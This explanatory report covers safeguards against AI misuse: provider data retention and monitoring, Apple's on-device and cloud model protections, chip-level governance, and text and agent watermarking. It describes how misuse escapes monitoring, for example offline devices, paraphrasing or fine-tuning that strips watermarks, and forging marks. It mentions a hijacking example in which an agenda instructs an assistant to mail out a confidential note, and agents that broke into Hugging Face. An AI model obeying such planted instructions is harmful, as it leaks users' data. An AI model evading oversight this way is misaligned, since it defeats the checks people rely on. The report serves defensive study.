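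OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default for most of its API and approves some customers for zero retention. It can withdraw that approval for particular models by notifying the customer in writing. Even under zero retention, it keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that staff can review and report them.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and replies are stored | Who can read content after a flag |
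|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default for its most capable models | With Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, temporary zero retention | Nowhere after processing | Nobody at Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options on | In the customer's cloud account | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, API default | With OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI staff |
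| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention, for customers under investigation for severe risks | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags the content | OpenAI staff |

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why many businesses objected to the 30-day rule. Some handle privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, under strict rules about who may see them. If another company stores that data, they may have to notify every client and rewrite contracts. Some Amazon cloud customers could also enforce their objections through a policy, described by InfoQ (2026), that blocks every retention setting except "none" across a company's accounts, apart from approved exceptions.

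People who never chose Claude have an even stronger privacy complaint. Users of the dating apps disclosed serious illnesses to characters they believed were human. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One request contained surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu, and others included working passwords. Nobody had asked these people whether Anthropic could store or read their data. Stored conversations can also leak, or a court can demand them, whatever rules the provider sets for its own staff.

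The safety case for keeping records rests partly on the same incidents. Without them, Anthropic would have found it much harder to recognise the dating network or connect GTG-1002's accounts. Retention can also protect customers, since a provider with records of normal activity is more likely to notice a stolen key. Thirty days is still a compromise, because an operation that sends a few careful requests each month could outlast the records, although Anthropic keeps flagged material for longer.

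Keeping the data with the customer answers much of the businesses' objection, but it depends on the customer being honest. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automated systems look for misuse over time and send flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. This should work well at a bank with one dishonest employee. If the customer were a platform like the one in the chikungunya case, the flags would go to the people evading the rules, so Anthropic still has to decide carefully which customers are eligible.

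OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also leaves the content with the customer, but it sends OpenAI the category and severity of each alert. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company can use this signal to decide whether to act, and that customers can share content if they want to appeal. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to rely on a dishonest customer to report itself. But its staff can't clear a false alarm by reading the conversation, which in the example above would leave them with about 1,000 unresolved alerts for every nine real cases.

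Some providers want to hide content even from the people who operate the servers. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. A related technique, remote attestation, lets the customer check which software is running. Apple's private cloud uses similar ideas. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who works on this at OpenAI, argues that such systems can include strong safety checks without routine human access, but names appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Updates are difficult because a provider that has found a new kind of attack wants to change its monitor at once, but a customer who has checked one version of the software then has to trust the next.

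### Evidence from outside the provider

When a model's provider has no records, investigators can turn to companies that rent out computers. These companies know who is paying, how much computing the customer uses and which outside addresses the machines contact, though they don't normally read what a customer's private model writes. Many people who want to run a model as large as GLM-5.3 will have to rent hardware. If a victim reports an attack from a rented machine, the host can identify the account and shut it down, but an attacker who owns enough hardware avoids this check. One of the data thieves in Anthropic's report used ten rented Amazon servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys.

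Victims' logs remain useful whichever model the attacker used. In July 2026, Microsoft described how intruders redirected guests on hotel Wi-Fi networks to malware, which it documented without Claude's records. Two months later, Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group had used the same method while running much of its operation through Claude, and added how the group had automated its work. Hugging Face likewise reconstructed the July intrusion from its own logs, although it did not know at first whose models were responsible.

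Incident reports can bring such fragments together if companies are willing to share them. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 tried to encourage sharing by offering companies legal protection for exchanging data about threats, though a company embarrassed by a breach may still prefer to say nothing. The act was close to expiring when Representative Shri Thanedar called for a ten-year extension at a December 2025 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

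Biological misuse is harder to find this way, because there may be no victim until an accident or attack happens. Earlier evidence has to come from people who see the physical work or pay for it, such as laboratory inspectors, DNA suppliers and funding agencies. Three of the five cases Anthropic disclosed involved state-supported programmes or a military institute, where the funder may be the organisation least likely to report a concern.

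## On-device models, with Apple's system as the example

A model on a phone, like a private copy of GLM-5.3, runs outside its developer's servers. But the phone's maker may control the software around the model, which gives it options that Z.ai, GLM's developer, doesn't have. Apple makes the device and its operating system, and runs the app store and a cloud service for requests the device can't handle.

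In June 2026, Apple announced its third generation of models, a set of five built in collaboration with Google. Two of them run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters (weights). AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, and it needs one of Apple's most capable chips. The other three run on servers. The strongest of these, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles agent tasks and complex reasoning, so the most demanding work, including much of what makes agents risky, happens on servers rather than on the phone.

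### Safeguards on the device

Apple trains its models to handle sensitive subjects in many languages and tests them with native speakers. It also uses guardrail models, which act as classifiers. Since 2025, other companies' apps have been able to call the on-device model through the Foundation Models framework, a set of developer tools (Apple, 2025). The framework screens the prompt and the reply, and returns an error to the app if it blocks either.

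These checks run in the operating system, outside the app and the model. This is useful because developers can train adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how Apple's model behaves in one app. An adapter might weaken the model's refusals, as other fine-tuning can, but the checks would still run. However, no server records users' jailbreak attempts.

Apple leaves some of the safety work to app developers. Its 2025 session *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* trains them in this work, and its developer agreement makes some of it mandatory. The relevant clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*, requires developers to follow Apple's acceptable-use rules and maintain "reasonable guardrails" in support of them. According to *Apple's Updated Developer Agreement Sets New Rules for On-Device AI*, Apple has not published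 a detailed definition of that phrase, but the clause gives it contractual grounds to reject or remove an app.

App review is therefore a form of account gating for apps. Reviewers can reject an app that advertises forged doctors' notes, but they don't examine the conversations people later have with the apps they approve. A Mac user may not need a reviewed app, because Apple provides a command-line tool that can make the on-device model available to other programs on the same computer. A developer's forum post, *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, quotes the tool's legal notice, which forbids programmatic use except where Apple expressly permits it. A licence condition like this restrains companies with a reputation to protect much more than it restrains someone writing a script at home.

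Apple's terms for users allow it to restrict "excessive, abusive, automated, fraudulent" use, judging by such things as volume, frequency and patterns of use, and to disable any feature without notice. Apple can easily enforce these terms on its servers. To enforce them on a phone, it needs the phone to count requests and to connect often enough to receive instructions. Someone who keeps a phone offline and declines updates can probably keep using the model already installed.

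Apple can't fix a safeguard on a device until the user installs new software. It can pressure people who are slow to update, because its terms allow it to require the latest version for some features.

| Safeguard of a hosted model | Apple's on-device model | Apple's cloud models |
|---|---|---|
| Account gating | Moved to the operating system and app store, which can check device, region and age | Kept |
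| Rate limits | Moved to the operating system, if Apple sets any | Kept |
| Refusals | Kept in the weights | Kept |
| Classifiers | Moved to the operating system | Kept, but nobody at Apple can read what they flag |
| Watermarks | Could move to the operating system | Could be kept |
| Usage monitoring | Lost, unless the device sends reports | Lost for content, kept for counts of requests |
| Repairs after release | Moved to system updates | Kept |

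### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's cloud service, Private Cloud Compute, is a hosted system whose operator has deliberately given up the ability to read requests. It originally ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes its extension in June 2026 to Google's data centres, where AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia processors. The service has five requirements:

- **Stateless computation:** a server uses the data in a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards.
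- **Enforceable guarantees:** the technical design enforces the privacy promises, so they don't rest on company policy alone.
- **No privileged runtime access:** staff have no special way into a running server, even to deal with a fault.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't go after one chosen person's data without attacking the system broadly.
- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

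The phone enforces much of this itself. It checks a server's software by remote attestation and sends the request only if Apple has approved that software. For Google's data centres, Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the machines in the service. For parts that could leak data if compromised, it requires proof based on hardware from at least two independent suppliers. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

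As under a zero-retention contract, classifiers can still work inside such a server, but an investigation like the one into GTG-1002 would not be possible. The non-targetability that protects a journalist from a spy would also stop Apple from picking out one suspect's requests. How much this reduces safety depends on what the models can do. Apple compares the new models only with one another and with its own earlier ones, which gives little idea of how much the new models could help an attacker.

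In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), Google employees Chung and Badhe examined how far public documents support such privacy claims, rating four systems from 0 to 3 on five kinds of control. Private Cloud Compute scored 2 for data retention because Apple specifies in detail how it avoids keeping requests. An independent examination of the service covered only how Apple sets up the servers, not how the AI behaves. Chung and Badhe also note that attestation identifies the software but can't show that an assistant used only the data a task required.

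### Gemini Nano and the limits of running locally

Google's closest equivalent to Apple's on-device model is Gemini Nano, which Android apps reach through a system service called AICore. According to the documents that Chung and Badhe examined, AICore keeps each app's requests separate and does not retain them, while each app is responsible for what it stores and how it uses the model's answers. Chung and Badhe could not establish from the documents who is accountable for the feature or how a user can complain, and they found the same gap for Apple's on-device framework. Their two assessors initially disagreed about how to rate Google's product on this point, and the final version uses the less favourable rating.

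Running a model locally determines where the computing happens, but not what data an assistant collects or what actions it takes. Chung and Badhe give an example of agent hijacking in which a meeting agenda contains an instruction to send a confidential note to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the harm is the same whether the model runs on a phone or in a data centre. A phone's operating system is well placed to prevent this, though, because it already controls which apps can read the calendar or send mail.

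### Closed models on locked devices

An iPhone starts only system software that Apple has cryptographically signed. To remove the guardrails from Apple's model, an owner would have to bypass that check, and Apple could later release an update to fix the flaw that let them do so. Apple therefore keeps some control over a model that runs on hundreds of millions of devices it doesn't own.

A person who runs GLM-5.3 on an ordinary computer needs nobody's signature and keeps only the safeguards they want.

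Apple's control covers only its own model. A Mac that runs AFM 3 Core can also run open-weight models, and so can many phone apps. The device's owner also has physical possession of the weights of any closed model stored on it. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a security study, inventoried 320 model files on a single test device running iPhone software. If someone extracted a working copy of a closed model and published it, the model would in practice become open-weight. For a model with 3 billion parameters, this would probably be a modest loss, which is one reason a company can accept the risk of shipping it. Anthropic would take a much greater risk by putting Mythos 5 on laptops.

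### How much memory a model needs

Memory largely determines which models people can run at home. The weights alone take up:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often store weights at 16 bits each and then round them to fewer, a process called quantisation, which costs some accuracy. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, a review of research on AI that people run themselves, describes models rounded to as few as 3 bits per weight. Apple trains its models to tolerate the rounding. Some examples:

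- 3 billion parameters at 2 bits: 3 billion × 2 ÷ 8 = 0.75 GB
- 20 billion parameters at 2 bits: 5 GB
- GLM-5.3, with about 320 billion parameters, at 4 bits: 160 GB
- 744 billion parameters at 4 bits: 372 GB

The first model fits easily in a modern phone's working memory, though it would need 6 GB at 16 bits per weight. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters and would leave too little memory for other apps, so Apple keeps it in the phone's slower flash storage and loads only the parts that suit each prompt.

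Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory. GLM-5.3 at 4 bits would fill five of these cards, leaving no memory for the conversation, and the 744-billion-parameter model would need at least twelve. Programs can keep part of a model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper, but the model then runs more slowly. Apple has sold a desktop Mac with 512 GB of memory, enough to hold the largest model on the list. Such machines are expensive for a household, but a criminal group could afford them.

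### How soon frontier performance reaches home computers

Epoch AI found that the performance of the best models becomes available on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 after 6 to 12 months. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG published in July 2025, scored 74 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent the previous December.

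The measurements end in August 2025, before any of the Mythos models. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the delay in everyday use may be longer. In a newer comparison that covers open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI found that they have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. Many of the strongest open models are too large for a single gaming graphics card, so home computers are presumably further behind.

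If the older estimate still held, and applied to hacking as well as science questions, a model running on one gaming card could match April's Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. That is very uncertain, because long cyberattacks demand more from a model than exam questions do. Phones should take longer, because they have much less memory.

### Governing AI through its chips

Some researchers want to put safeguards in the hardware, because every model needs a chip, no matter who controls its weights. Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, has assessed these ideas in two papers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) covers controls on chips and data centres, and *Beyond Training* (September 2026) covers controls on inference, the running of a finished model.

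Attestation could show a regulator that a data centre is running an approved model with its filters on. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip records a fingerprint of the software the machine loads and signs the record with the key. The regulator then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones. A workload certificate would also link each answer to the prompt, the weights and the protected hardware that produced it.

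A location check uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 km in total, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without a copy of its signing key or another chip to answer for it. Ansari cites research estimating that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

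| Control | Ansari's rating for commercial data centres | Problem on an unconnected home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping inference in a chosen region | Deployable now | No provider chooses where the model runs |
| Location check on a chip | Near-term for software versions | The chip never receives the question |
| Attestation of inference | Near-term, roughly 2 to 3 years | Nobody asks for the proof |
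| Certificate for each answer | Needs roughly 5 to 10 years of research | The owner can discard it |
| Off-switch in the chip | Needs research | Chips already sold don't have one |

Ansari rates 15 of 20 controls on inference as deployable now, including usage accounting, rate limits and output filters. The rating means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on it against a determined opponent. Ansari judges 17 of the 20 inadequate against a state that runs its own servers, and the other three only partly effective.

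The ratings are based on products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and none of the four companies yet offers attestation through its ordinary model interface. Apple's service suggests that the engineering is further along than those products indicate. But Apple built its system to assure users that nobody is reading their requests, whereas a regulator would want assurance about which model is answering and what it refuses to do.

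Attestation works in Apple's service because the phone withholds the user's data until the proof arrives. A regulator could similarly forbid a data centre to operate without attestation. But the owner of a private model on an offline computer needs nothing that someone else is withholding. Ansari treats such computers as a gap in coverage, with "no shared monitoring substrate at all", rather than rating them separately, and suggests controls in the chip itself as the fallback.

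An off-switch could in principle work offline. In one design, the chip needs a new signed licence at regular intervals and stops, or slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed, when the old one expires. Research that Ansari cites estimates that a related technology, on-chip metering of computation, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough new chips to be in use. Computers sold before then would be unaffected. It would also be hard to tell from a count of calculations whether a model is planning a cyberattack or correcting an essay, and gaming cards do billions of similar calculations to draw pictures. A rule that covered private models would therefore have to cover an enormous number of harmless machines.

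### Surveillance and concentrated power

Monitoring inference is more intrusive than monitoring training because it concerns what individual people ask. Ansari compares it to surveillance of communications and says it is unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR would allow monitoring detailed enough for enforcement. Attestation could reduce the intrusion by proving which model ran without revealing the conversation, but no legal framework yet requires it in that form.

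An off-switch raises a different objection, because whoever issues the licences could shut down a company's or a country's computers. The shutdown of Fable 5 showed how quickly a government can cut off foreign users of a hosted model, and a licence in the chip would extend that power to models they run themselves. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable. The Clipper chip, an American encryption device whose keys officials could obtain, met similar distrust in the 1990s. Several governments could share control of the licences, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

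Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer at Drexel University, makes the case for leaving local AI outside such systems. Doctors can use it to anonymise radiology reports, and lawyers can keep clients' confidential information off other companies' servers. Political activists can work without a provider or a government logging their prompts, and no company can raise the price or withdraw the model. These benefits depend on the same lack of outside control that prevents monitoring. Sokhansanj acknowledges the dangers in biology, cybersecurity and propaganda, but notes that direct evidence of misuse is limited because local use is hard to trace.

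He proposes measures that don't require control of every machine: records of where content came from, safer computing environments that users can configure, shared oversight by open-source developers, and protection from liability for those who act responsibly. Such measures could make good safeguards the easy choice for a hospital or a small software company, much as Apple's framework does for app makers, but a criminal can decline all of them.

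## Text watermarks in hosted and open-weight models

Sokhansanj proposed several measures for AI that people run themselves, including keeping records of where content came from. A watermark puts such a record into the text, where it survives copying and pasting. Watermarks work well when a provider adds them on its own servers. Researchers are still looking for one that lasts in an open-weight model.

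### Green and red tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 or more. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token at random, so likelier tokens come up more often. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a watermark that acts just before the pick:

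1. The software combines the preceding token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part. The same key and preceding token always produce the same division.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The sampler, the part of the software that picks tokens, chooses one using the adjusted probabilities. The process then starts again with a new division.

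A typical bonus is 2, which multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If a green word and a red word are equally likely, the green one's chance rises from 50 to 88 per cent. But if the model gives a red word a 99.9 per cent chance, as it might for "Obama" after "Barack", the sampler still picks that word more than 99 per cent of the time. The watermark therefore mainly affects choices where several words would fit, and readers don't notice it.

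The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the division at each position, counts the green tokens and calculates:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

- g is the number of green tokens in the text.
- T is the total number of tokens.
- γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that is green.
- z is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the count expected by chance.

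Someone who doesn't know the key will use green tokens at about the rate γ. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.25), and the detector counts 90 green tokens. Chance would produce about 200 × 0.25 = 50, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1. So z is (90 − 50) ÷ 6.1, or about 6.5.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a text as watermarked if z is above 4, which takes 75 green tokens in this example. At that threshold, about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would trigger the detector by chance. A university that checked a million honest essays would wrongly flag about 30.

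Short texts provide less evidence. If a 50-token excerpt had the same proportion of green tokens as the example, z would be only about 3.3. In one experiment with 200-token texts and half the vocabulary green, the detector found 98.4 per cent of the marked texts. Most of the texts it missed were ones in which the model had few choices, for instance because it was reproducing a memorised passage.

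Light editing rarely removes the watermark from a long text. If a text has 1,000 tokens, all green, and half the vocabulary is green, an editor who knew every division of the vocabulary could change 200 tokens and turn at most 400 red, because each change also affects the division for the next token. Even then, z would still be about 6.3. An editor without the key would turn only about 200 red, leaving z at about 19. Paraphrasing the whole text with another model is much more effective, because it replaces or rearranges far more of the tokens.

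Keeping the pattern secret also makes forgery harder. Someone who works out enough of it can write malicious text that the detector attributes to the provider's model.

### SynthID-Text

Google uses a different method, SynthID-Text, to watermark Gemini's text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes how it picks each token through a knockout tournament. In a three-round version, the software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats. The key and the four preceding tokens determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1 in each round. Candidates compete in pairs, and the higher score wins, with ties settled at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token. The researchers generally used 30 rounds.

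The detector averages these scores over the whole text. Tokens that won a tournament tend to have more scores of one, so marked text averages higher than text written without the key. With two candidates in each contest, the method leaves each token's chance of selection unchanged on average over the random scores. A green-list bonus, by contrast, always makes some words more likely than the model's own probabilities would make them.

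Google tested SynthID-Text by sending some of Gemini's traffic to a watermarked model and an equal amount to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 percentage points and thumbs-down rates by 0.02, both well within what chance would produce. In a separate test on a smaller model, the watermark increased generation time per token by 0.57 per cent. Providers therefore have little reason to omit the watermark on grounds of quality or speed.

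Google DeepMind (2024) introduced text watermarking in the Gemini app and website in May 2024. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a staff member first answered that text from the API had no watermark. The answer was corrected on 19 August 2026 to state that the API's text does carry one, as does text from the developer tools AI Studio and Antigravity.

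Google's published totals do not show how much text it has marked. Google's *SynthID Detector* counted more than 10 billion marked items in May 2025, but that total combined text with images, audio and video. A year later, eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) reported more than 100 billion marked images and videos, a figure that excluded text. Google (2026) announced that OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs were adopting SynthID, as Nvidia had done earlier. It acknowledged that the system works at scale only if more companies mark their content.

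Google watermarks much more content than the public can check. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, anyone can now use Google's detector on images, video and audio from Google and its partners, but the listed formats don't include text. In the forum thread, Google's staff confirmed that no public tool can check text from the hosted Gemini API. An editor who suspects an article came from Gemini therefore can't use the watermark to find out.

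If the detector were open to everyone, people could test edited versions of a text until the watermark disappeared. Google could limit the number of checks per account, as providers limit requests to a model, and still let a newspaper or school check an occasional text.

### Who picks the words

Both methods act after the model has used its weights to calculate how likely each word is. Separate software then chooses each word and adds the watermark. Google runs this software on its own servers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model runs their own software and decides whether it adds a watermark.

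Each company that hosts an open-weight model also decides whether to watermark its output, so one might mark all the text it generates for customers and another none. The Decoder reports that Google released SynthID-Text as open source, so either company could add it using its own keys.

Text watermarking depends on who controls the software that picks the words, and that may not be the machine's owner. On an iPhone, for example, Apple controls that software.

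### Putting the mark in the weights

A developer that can't control the sampler can try to change the probabilities the model produces, so that ordinary sampling generates watermarked text without extra software.

One way to watermark an open-weight model's text is to train the model to imitate a watermarked one. A "teacher" model produces text with a green-list watermark, and a "student" model is trained on that text, or on the teacher's adjusted probabilities, until it favours the same tokens. The original detector then works on the student's output, even though the student is trained without the key. The same effect could help a provider investigate distillation, since a rival model trained on the provider's watermarked answers may reproduce some of the watermark. A faster alternative is to edit the weights directly, for example by adding a little random noise that the developer records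 and later tests for.

People routinely modify open models after downloading them, which might damage such a watermark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2025) tested the effect of four common modifications: quantisation, fine-tuning, pruning and merging. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and merging combines the weights of two or more models into one without further training.

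The researchers watermarked Llama 2 7B, modified it, and had each version write 100 texts of 200 tokens. The table shows the share of texts that the detector recognised for three of the five methods they tested.

| Modification | Imitating a green-list teacher | GaussMark (noise in existing weights) | Unremovable (noise in an added layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits (GPTQ) | 99% | 96% | 99% |
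| Pruning half the weights (WANDA) | 100% | 97% | Not tested |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| The same, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |

Quantisation and pruning did little damage to the watermarks, probably because both aim to preserve the model's behaviour. Merging a watermarked model with an unmarked one weakened the watermark in proportion to the share of unmarked weights. Fine-tuning on general web text destroyed every watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues allowed the detector to flag 5 per cent of unmarked texts, compared with 3 in 100,000 in the original green-list test. The results would look worse under a stricter limit on false positives.

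The Unremovable watermark survived merging best, but it adds a component that no prominent open-weight model has, so a user could remove the watermark by leaving that component out. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore don't consider it durable.

Fine-tuning on mathematics weakened the watermark in ordinary prose less than fine-tuning on web text did, but the watermark faded faster in mathematical answers. A model adapted for one subject may therefore lose its watermark in that subject, where people use it most, while keeping it in other text.

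Longer training on marked text helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. The researchers trained small GPT-2-type models on about 9 billion tokens of marked text rather than the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector identified 81 to 91 per cent of these models' texts, compared with 48 per cent for the standard version, while flagging 1 per cent of unmarked texts. After the same amount of fine-tuning on web text, it identified 57 to 63 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the standard version. Repeating this with a large model would be expensive.

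### Two attempts at more durable marks

Merging models is popular and takes little computing power, but it can remove a watermark unintentionally. Someone might, for example, combine a model tuned for German with one tuned for mathematics just to get both skills. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026) describes a training method meant to help watermarks survive merging. At each training step, the software temporarily blends the marked model with the unmarked original in random proportions, then adjusts the marked model so that the blend would produce watermarked text.

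The group tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning one copy of the watermarked model on German and another on mathematics, then merging the two in equal parts with SLERP, a common method. The detector flagged 1 per cent of texts without a watermark.

| Test prompts | Standard training, original | Standard training, merged | Merge-resistant training, original | Merge-resistant training, merged |
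|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.7% | 34.8% | 98.0% | 47.0% |
| German | 98.8% | 21.6% | 99.0% | 70.4% |
| Mathematics | 95.8% | 8.3% | 96.4% | 53.0% |

With merge-resistant training, the merged model had a stronger watermark than either of the fine-tuned models it combined. Averaging dilutes what each model learned in fine-tuning, and the training had made the mark robust to dilution. The gains were larger for two other types of watermark when the marked model was merged equally with the unmarked original. Detection of English text rose from about 7 to 88 per cent for one type and from about 2 to 87 per cent for the other.

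The method does little to protect the watermark from fine-tuning alone. After both models were fine-tuned on German, the detector found the watermark in 17.1 per cent of German texts from the merge-resistant model and 14.0 per cent from the standard one.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, August 2026) changes only the model's last layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each token. It adds a fixed set of numbers to this layer. These numbers link the internal state to one of several green lists and raise the scores of the tokens on that list. Passages with similar meanings tend to select similar lists, so a paraphrase may keep much of the mark.

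To check a text, the developer compares how likely it is under the marked model and under the original. OpenStamp's detector found at least 99 per cent of marked texts while flagging 1 per cent of unmarked ones. After another model had paraphrased the marked texts, the detector still found 91 per cent of those from Llama 2 7B and 79 per cent of those from Mistral 7B. The imitation method found about 60 per cent for each.

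Bakshi and colleagues also tested instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests instead of continuing a text. Developers commonly do this before offering a model as a chatbot. When the fine-tuned models continued news articles, detection stayed above 99 per cent. When they answered instructions, which is closer to how most people use a chatbot, detection was 70 per cent for Llama and 45 per cent for Mistral.

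Quantisation again had almost no effect. Longer fine-tuning on web text weakened OpenStamp, but less than it weakened the other methods in the comparison. Replacing the marked layer with a blank one and retraining only that layer would remove the mark, but in a test the model still predicted ordinary text far worse than before after 800 million tokens of training.

OpenStamp works only if the developer keeps the original last layer private, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and find the mark. It therefore can't be applied to a model like GLM-5.3, whose original weights are already public. The detector also has to run the model, and its score lacks the fixed error rate that the green-list formula provides. In practice, the developer would offer detection through an API, so outsiders would depend on the developer to keep that service running even though the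 mark is in the weights.

### Marking what agents do

An agent may work for hours and write very little ordinary prose. Its output is largely code, tool calls and short messages, in which a programming language, a form or an earlier instruction determines most tokens.

Suppose an office assistant orders a cake by sending 40 tokens to a bakery's website. The form, date and address determine 32 of them, and the assistant freely chooses the other 8. If all 8 are green, along with a quarter of the fixed tokens, as expected by chance, the order has 16 green tokens, compared with the 10 expected from chance alone. The standard deviation is about 2.7, so z is about 2.2, well below the threshold of 4. Five such orders examined together would give a z of about 4.9, but if they went to five different shops, each shop would have only one order to test.

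Watermarks are easier to detect in longer pieces of code. In Bakshi and colleagues' tests on Python code, counting green tokens identified fewer than half of the watermarked samples with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. A detector that compared likelihoods, as OpenStamp's does, found about 90 per cent of samples with the same watermark. This second detector needs access to the model, however, and a short tool call would still contain little evidence. In the forum thread about Gemini, a developer asked whether the watermark also applies to structured output such as JSON, which tool calls often use. Google's published reply did not address this.

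An outsider trying to detect a watermark may also see only the agent's external actions and not its text, as *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) notes. Some researchers have therefore tried to put the watermark in the agent's choice of actions. An agent often has several reasonable next steps, such as checking a calendar or searching for a room, and a secret key can influence which one it takes first.

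*Agent Guide* (2025), an early watermark for agent behaviour, applies the green-list idea by making some of the agent's options slightly more likely. This could make the agent worse at its job if it repeatedly led to less suitable steps. *AgentMark* (2026) tries to avoid this. The model lists its possible next steps with a probability for each, and the key affects only how the software draws from that list.

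In a simplified example, the assistant gives checking the calendar a probability of 50 per cent, sending an e-mail 30 per cent and searching the web 20 per cent. The software uses the key to generate a number between 0 and 1. The assistant checks the calendar if the number is below 0.5, sends the e-mail if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and otherwise searches the web. Over many steps, it takes each action as often as it would have without the watermark, but someone with the key can test whether its choices match the numbers. AgentMark can also spread a message, such as an identifier, over many steps so that a detector can recover it even if part of the record is missing.

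*Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* puts the signal in the order of actions, so the next step that the key favours depends on the agent's earlier actions. The detector doesn't need the exact position of each action in the full record.

Behavioral watermarks for agents require more cooperation than text watermarks. In *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), the agent's owner has to log the probability of every available action and share a secret key with whoever checks the record. Anyone with the key could forge the mark, so the method assumes that everyone who has it is honest. The method also leaves some choices unmarked. For example, when the agent writes a search query on a shopping site, the system treats the query as the only possible action, so the key can't affect the choice.

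A behavioural mark might have helped Hugging Face identify the agents that broke into its systems in July. But OpenAI would have had to mark its agents beforehand, keep the probabilities and help with the check. The agents also met conditions nobody had planned for, and *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) describes how to reliably recover a mark in changing conditions as an open question. A criminal running a private agent would have no reason to add a mark. For now, these methods are better suited to a company that wants to prove which of its own agents did something.

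### The value of an imperfect mark

A determined person can avoid every watermark described here, if only by using a model without one. Many people don't try to. They ask Gemini for a product description or a school essay and paste in the answer. A watermark can identify much of this text with very little overhead, if someone can check for it.

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 reviews, of which AI wrote 500. People copied 400 of these unchanged from services that mark their text, and the other 100 came from elsewhere and have no mark. If the detector finds 98 per cent of the marked reviews, it identifies 392. AI wrote 108 of the remaining 608, or 18 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before. But the detector would find none of the AI-written reviews if one company had produced all 500 with a private, unmarked model. The lack of a mark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote a text if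 its author had a reason to hide where it came from.

Some uses of watermarks, such as filtering AI-generated text out of the data that developers collect to train new models, don't involve catching anyone. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mention this use. Developers can tolerate missing some of the text because each text they remove still improves the data.

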